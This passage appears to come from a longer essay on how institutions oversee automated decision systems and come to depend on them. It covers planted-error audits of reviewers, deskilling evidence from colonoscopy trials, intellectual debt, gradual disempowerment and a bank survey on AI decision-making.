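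Better information about the system may help reviewers too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a coloured light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The light gave them a second opinion on each case, but it could fail if all the models missed the same error.

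An office could also plant errors in routine work by slipping 100 requests with known wrong outputs into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch, while making sure that none of the decisions takes effect. If reviewers catch 30, the true catch rate is probably between about 21% and 39%. This is the most useful of the repairs, because the office needs that rate and can't get it from its ordinary records. The office would also have to include some requests with known correct outputs, to measure how often reviewers wrongly overturn them. Otherwise it might reward reviewers for being suspicious of everything. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so staff should base them on mistakes that appeals have uncovered.

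A less expensive way to check human review is to audit how quickly officers approve files. If an officer approves a 30-page file in eight seconds, they haven't read it. But a slow approval isn't necessarily careful, and officers who know about the audit can leave a file open while they do something else. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends recording review time alongside rejection rates, reasons, training and whether reviewers are free to decide, and then examining individual cases. It warns that a high correction rate doesn't prove that oversight is good.

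The invented example shows how misleading that rate can be. The reviewers who left the office with 238 errors overturned 158 decisions, or 1.6%. Perfect reviewers would have overturned 200, or 2%. A manager who looked only at the rate would see little difference, although 98 of the 158 decisions they overturned had been correct. A reviewer of a very accurate system ought to agree with it nearly all the time, but some official guidance treats frequent agreement as a sign of rubber-stamping.

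If tests show that universal review adds errors, the office could drop it and move the staff to risky cases and appeals. Green objects to relying on appeals because many people lack the knowledge or means to use them, and the harm may be done before anyone looks at the case. The office would need to check whether claimants know how to appeal and whether a different person re-examines their case. It could also have staff investigate a random sample of unchallenged refusals to find mistakes that appeals miss.

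## How institutions become unable to do without a system

A benefits office that stops trusting its fraud score can switch it off, but by then it may have no other way to decide claims. Three questions help show how much an institution depends on a system: could it notice that the system is wrong, could it refuse the system's output, and could it do the work another way?

An institution can keep one of these abilities and lose another. Everyone in an office notices a power cut at once, but nobody can get much done during it. Idaho let people appeal when a formula cut their care budgets, but the officials who heard the appeals said they had no authority to question the formula's result. Houston's school district never checked its teacher scores, so it couldn't notice a wrong one, but it could manage without the scores and eventually stopped using them.

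### How an office loses each ability

Suppose 100 officers decide 10,000 benefit requests a week by hand. The office buys software that scores requests for fraud, and it works well. For a year, staff investigate a random sample of its results and rarely find a mistake, so the managers cancel the checks to save money. From then on, the office learns of errors only when claimants complain.

The managers then redesign the work around the score. They shorten the form to the facts the system uses, close the team that telephoned employers, promise a decision within a day, and keep only 30 officers. If they switched the system off, those officers could decide 3,000 requests a week, and the backlog would grow by 7,000 a week. The managers still have the authority to refuse the system's outputs, but using that authority would leave thousands of people waiting for money.

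The people who remember the old method gradually leave. If 15% of the staff go each year and their replacements learn only the new procedure, the share who have ever decided a request unaided after $t$ years is

$$0.85^t$$

This comes to 44% after five years and 20%, or six of the 30 officers, after ten. Even if the old manual is still on a shelf, a newcomer won't learn from it which payslips look wrong.

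Later systems then build on the earlier one's outputs. Suppose the office has refused 1,000 people with high scores, 70 of them were honest, and ten of those won an appeal. Its records show 990 frauds, so 99% of the refusals appear correct when only 93% were. A new model trained on these records will learn from 60 honest people labelled as fraudsters. If the housing department treats past refusals as a warning sign, it will inherit the same mistakes, and correcting the first model won't remove them.

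Each step toward relying on a system saves money, and managers never have to decide to become dependent on it. Competition and the fear of looking negligent for not using a better system add to the pressure. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that companies which keep strict human oversight may become uncompetitive. They also expect companies and workers to invest less in skills that those companies and workers think a machine will replace. An institution could therefore lose skilled people before the system is good enough to do their work.

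### From incomprehensible programs to intellectual debt

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, worried about this kind of dependence when programs still consisted mostly of rules that people wrote. *Science and the Compulsive Programmer* (1976), a chapter of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, describes programmers obsessed with building very large systems. In a passage quoted in *The nerd is the enemy of civilisation*, he says that they almost never document their programs, so a computing centre may come to depend on the one person who understands them. He compares this person to a bank employee who does little work but keeps his job because only he knows the safe's combination.

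Weizenbaum thought computers should not handle many kinds of decision, including law cases and battlefield planning. According to the University of St Andrews lecture slides *What computers shouldn't do*, one of his main reasons was that large AI programs are incomprehensible. Rosenberg (1980) argued in an MIT master's thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, that a system's incomprehensibility is strongly related to how much people have to trust it.

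Weizenbaum's computing centre could at least pay the programmer to explain the code. With a learned system, nobody knows the combination to the safe.

In a 2019 New Yorker essay, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain argued that people should worry about "what will happen when A.I. gets it right" as well as about its mistakes (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking*, 2019). When AI is right, people collect useful answers without any theory to explain them. Zittrain calls this *intellectual debt*, by analogy with the technical debt programmers take on when they choose a quick fix that will need more work later. People expect to find the explanation eventually, but in a passage quoted on Slashdot, he says that too often they never do, or don't even know where the debt is building up.

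Zittrain's *Intellectual Debt*, a longer version of the argument, starts with modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake by a mechanism its leaflet describes as unknown. For a single drug, this intellectual debt may be worth taking on, since trials can show that the drug works and doctors can stop prescribing it if patients react badly.

The debt becomes more expensive as unexplained answers start to interact. Among $n$ drugs or systems there are

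$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs, so ten systems have 45 possible interactions between two of them, and 20 have 190. A theory of how each one works would suggest which pairs are dangerous. Without a theory, an institution has to test them all or wait for something to go wrong. It could also have tested every system separately, found each one reliable, and still be surprised by what they do together.

### Whether people lose their skills

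Medical researchers have named three ways in which AI can damage skill, using terms that *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* attributes to Berzin and Topol. *Deskilling* is the loss of an ability that someone had, while *never-skilling* is the failure to develop it because AI does the work through which people would have learned. *Mis-skilling* is learning the wrong thing from faulty output. The usual explanation for deskilling, according to *Ontological deskilling*, is that people who delegate a task get fewer chances to repeat it and have their mistakes corrected.

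Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies that Polish doctors performed without AI before and after they began using it in others. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to the HMP Global Learning Network. The true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Fortune (2025) reports that the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible.

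The observational study compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them, such as the doctors' workload. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave a similar warning in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Budzyń and colleagues concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might" reduce detection.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

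| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After accounting for differences between doctors, Pedersen and colleagues estimated that the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were almost the same as at the start. Without this adjustment, the doctors seem to have kept some of the gain, but that is misleading because three doctors with low detection rates did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase.

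The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. Troya and colleagues found earlier that doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when the software was on. This is one possible mechanism, and it sounds like a habit doctors could reverse.

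The Norwegian result has its own weaknesses. The less experienced doctors performed their final-phase examinations an average of 17 months after their first-phase ones, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The trial also counted larger polyps, whose size doctors estimated by eye, instead of laboratory-confirmed adenomas.

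Neither study tests never-skilling, which is the greater danger for an institution over ten or twenty years. Even the least experienced Norwegian doctors had performed 100 colonoscopies before the trial. A hospital whose trainees had always used AI would have doctors unlike any in these studies. Evidence from education suggests the design of the software matters. Zhu and colleagues cite one study in which people who had unrestricted AI help later performed worse without it, and another in which a structured AI tutor helped people learn.

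### Why adding checks may not help

An institution that can't follow what its system does will probably add monitoring. Schliesser argues that this tends to create new opacity, just as a ruler's inspectors need watching. He told one reader that earlier attempts to make organisations more transparent had produced databases that almost nobody now knows how to preserve. He thinks language models make this worse because institutions put them into the administrative processes meant to manage opacity, and then redesign those processes around the models.

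If the benefits office bought a second model to check the first, someone would have to validate the second. Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect that any review of an AI-run bureaucracy may depend on more AI.

But a check can be much simpler than the thing it checks. Anyone who can count can understand the random control group that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses, and a proof checker's kernel is far smaller than the model whose proofs it accepts. Schliesser also accepts that diminishing returns limit the process he describes. His argument is therefore a good reason to prefer simple checks, but a weaker reason to think checking is futile.

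Simple checks still need people who can interpret the results. In *Automation Without Understanding*, Park argues that people take mathematical understanding for granted, as they do clean water, until it deteriorates. Machines can increasingly supply proofs, but people need years of training to develop mathematical understanding. Recorded lectures won't preserve it. Park points out that even if surgeons filmed every operation ever performed, no one would attempt open-heart surgery based on the films alone.

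Park's best example concerns a small neural network that researchers trained to do modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. They found that it had learned to turn addition into rotation around a circle. They could recognise this only because they already knew the mathematics. If nobody had known it, the researchers could have inspected every weight and still not understood how the network worked.

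Park warns that American universities are training fewer mathematicians. George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026, and Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half. Park mainly blames budget cuts and restructuring, along with the idea that machines make human mathematicians unnecessary, so these figures don't show that AI caused the decline. But an institution that loses its experts to budget cuts is just as dependent on AI as one that replaced them with it.

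Park also argues that formal proof checking takes human expertise, since people have to build the libraries it relies on. That has become less true since Park wrote in July, because AI now writes much of the formal code. But checking the Riemann hypothesis proof went quickly partly because human experts had already vetted the formal statement.

### Whether AI weakens institutions in general

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey go much further, calling current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as courts, universities and the press. They argue that AI undermines expertise, removes the moments when people reflect on rules and contest them, and isolates colleagues from each other.

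Hartzog and Silbey's most useful point here is that an institution that replaces an employee with AI loses the transfer of knowledge from one employee to the next, even if the AI does the job well. A person who takes over a job learns how it is done and adapts it to new circumstances. Their example of the value of human judgement is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders in 1983 by not reporting an apparent American missile attack, which turned out to be a false alarm. They also think officials' objections carry a weight that an AI's would lack, because officials who speak up risk their jobs.

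Other parts of Hartzog and Silbey's argument are less convincing. They say that staff lose their skills when AI is right and waste time repairing its errors when it is wrong, so an institution loses either way. But staff who often repair errors are also practising their skills, so the two harms should partly offset each other. Hartzog and Silbey also claim that AI can only look backwards and rarely produces truly original ideas. The AI disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture is strong evidence against that.

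Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson argue that AI can make a bureaucracy more transparent if people remain clearly accountable and can verify that the system works. Hartzog and Silbey consider this view but reply that the temptation to take shortcuts will defeat such safeguards. That may often happen, but "death sentence" is too strong. The designers of the British fraud model showed that it can be avoided by hiding the score from the staff who make the decisions.

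Kulveit and colleagues apply a similar worry to whole societies. Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need people to work, pay taxes and staff the army. If AI did all this work, that need would disappear. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and so have less reason to listen to them. Companies enriched by AI could use their money to influence politics and culture, so people who lost influence in one area would lose it in others. Eventually people might be unable to influence what happens to them, even though every AI system had done what its owner asked.

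Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out resistance that would slow it down. Jedlička expects major conflict and thinks that the mere prospect of powerful AI could provoke it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice the problem and coordinate, but they argue that pressure from several directions at once would make this difficult.

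Resistance has been common so far, and the teachers in Houston and the disabled people in Arkansas who sued both succeeded at least in part. But Houston could appraise teachers without the scores, and Arkansas had only recently stopped using nurses to set care hours. Once an institution has no other way to work, a court will find it much harder to stop it from using a system.

### What bankers told two software companies

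A survey published in October 2026 offers some evidence about banks, though the software companies SAS and Microsoft helped produce it. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the research company FT Longitude worked with them to survey 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. All but one of the banks used AI in credit and risk decisions, and 76% expected AI to make such decisions autonomously and at scale by 2031. Of the leaders, 63% would be willing to use a black-box model if it performed better than one they could explain.

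SAS and Microsoft sell AI, and evidence that banks manage AI poorly helps sell software to manage it, so the figures need careful reading. Only 19% of banks monitored in real time whether their models were drifting away from current conditions, but a bank may not need to. Borrowers usually take months to default, so regularly comparing forecasts with results could catch many problems. The 42% of banks with no defined "kill switch" for a model that crosses preset limits could presumably still turn one off, though perhaps too slowly.

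Gibson also reports that 92% of respondents knew of at least one language model developed or running outside the bank's formal controls. This is more worrying, because a bank can't plan to do without a system its managers have never listed. None of these figures establishes whether a bank could process its loan applications for a week without AI, but regulators could find out by asking banks to try.

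### Reasons to expect less dependence

Schliesser worries about opacity, but he also predicts, more hopefully, that AI will make real expertise more valuable. As AI produces more answers, institutions will need more skilled people to check them. Checking will also get harder, since AI will solve the easy problems first and people will know less about the ones that remain. Schliesser leaves open whether experts will be paid for this extra value.

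He is probably right about the need for experts, but that doesn't mean anyone will train them. A bank that spends five years training a loan officer may lose that person to a competitor that spent nothing, so every bank has a reason to leave the training to others. AI makes this worse if it takes over the routine cases that beginners used to learn from. Demand for experts could therefore rise while the supply falls.

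The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect change to come slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Only a quarter of US business establishments use AI, which fits their view that adoption will be slow. But the US military used AI heavily in its opening attack on Iran, even though mistakes there are as dangerous as anywhere. At the software company that doubled its output with AI, people reviewed a smaller share of the changes than before, which is hard to reconcile with a growing role for human control. Slow adoption across the economy also wouldn't keep the institutions that adopt early from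 becoming dependent on AI.

A more basic objection is that people have always depended on things they don't understand. Zhu and colleagues write that no individual needs to understand everything, as long as a group can find the right expertise, combine it, and renew it as members leave. The owner of a refrigerator knows little about how it works, but when it breaks, the owner notices that the milk is warm and can call a mechanic or buy another one.

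This is a good reply to anyone who thinks ignorance alone makes a person harmfully dependent. It doesn't help the office whose fraud score has gone wrong, because nothing there makes the failure obvious. A reader of Schliesser's essay on expertise, who signs as "J, not that one", suggests that the problem could become permanent if influential people agreed that the AI never makes mistakes and treated every apparent mistake as the user's fault.

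Battistoli, the commenter who compared AI with a bureaucracy, thought the only safeguard might be a complete parallel organisation of people, ready to take over. Few institutions could afford one, but having people do a small sample of the work themselves would preserve some of the same abilities. If the invented office had its 30 officers decide 2% of requests without the score, each would handle about seven such requests a week. The officers would stay in practice, newcomers would learn from them, and the office could compare their findings with the system's.

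Thirty officers still couldn't decide 10,000 requests a week, so the office also needs a plan for the day it switches the system off. Instead of restoring the old method, it could pay every advance while the system was down and check the claims afterwards. If 5% of requests are fraudulent, the office would make about 500 wrongful payments a week, some of which it could recover. Zhu and colleagues recommend testing such handovers in advance, which the office could do by switching the system off for a day.
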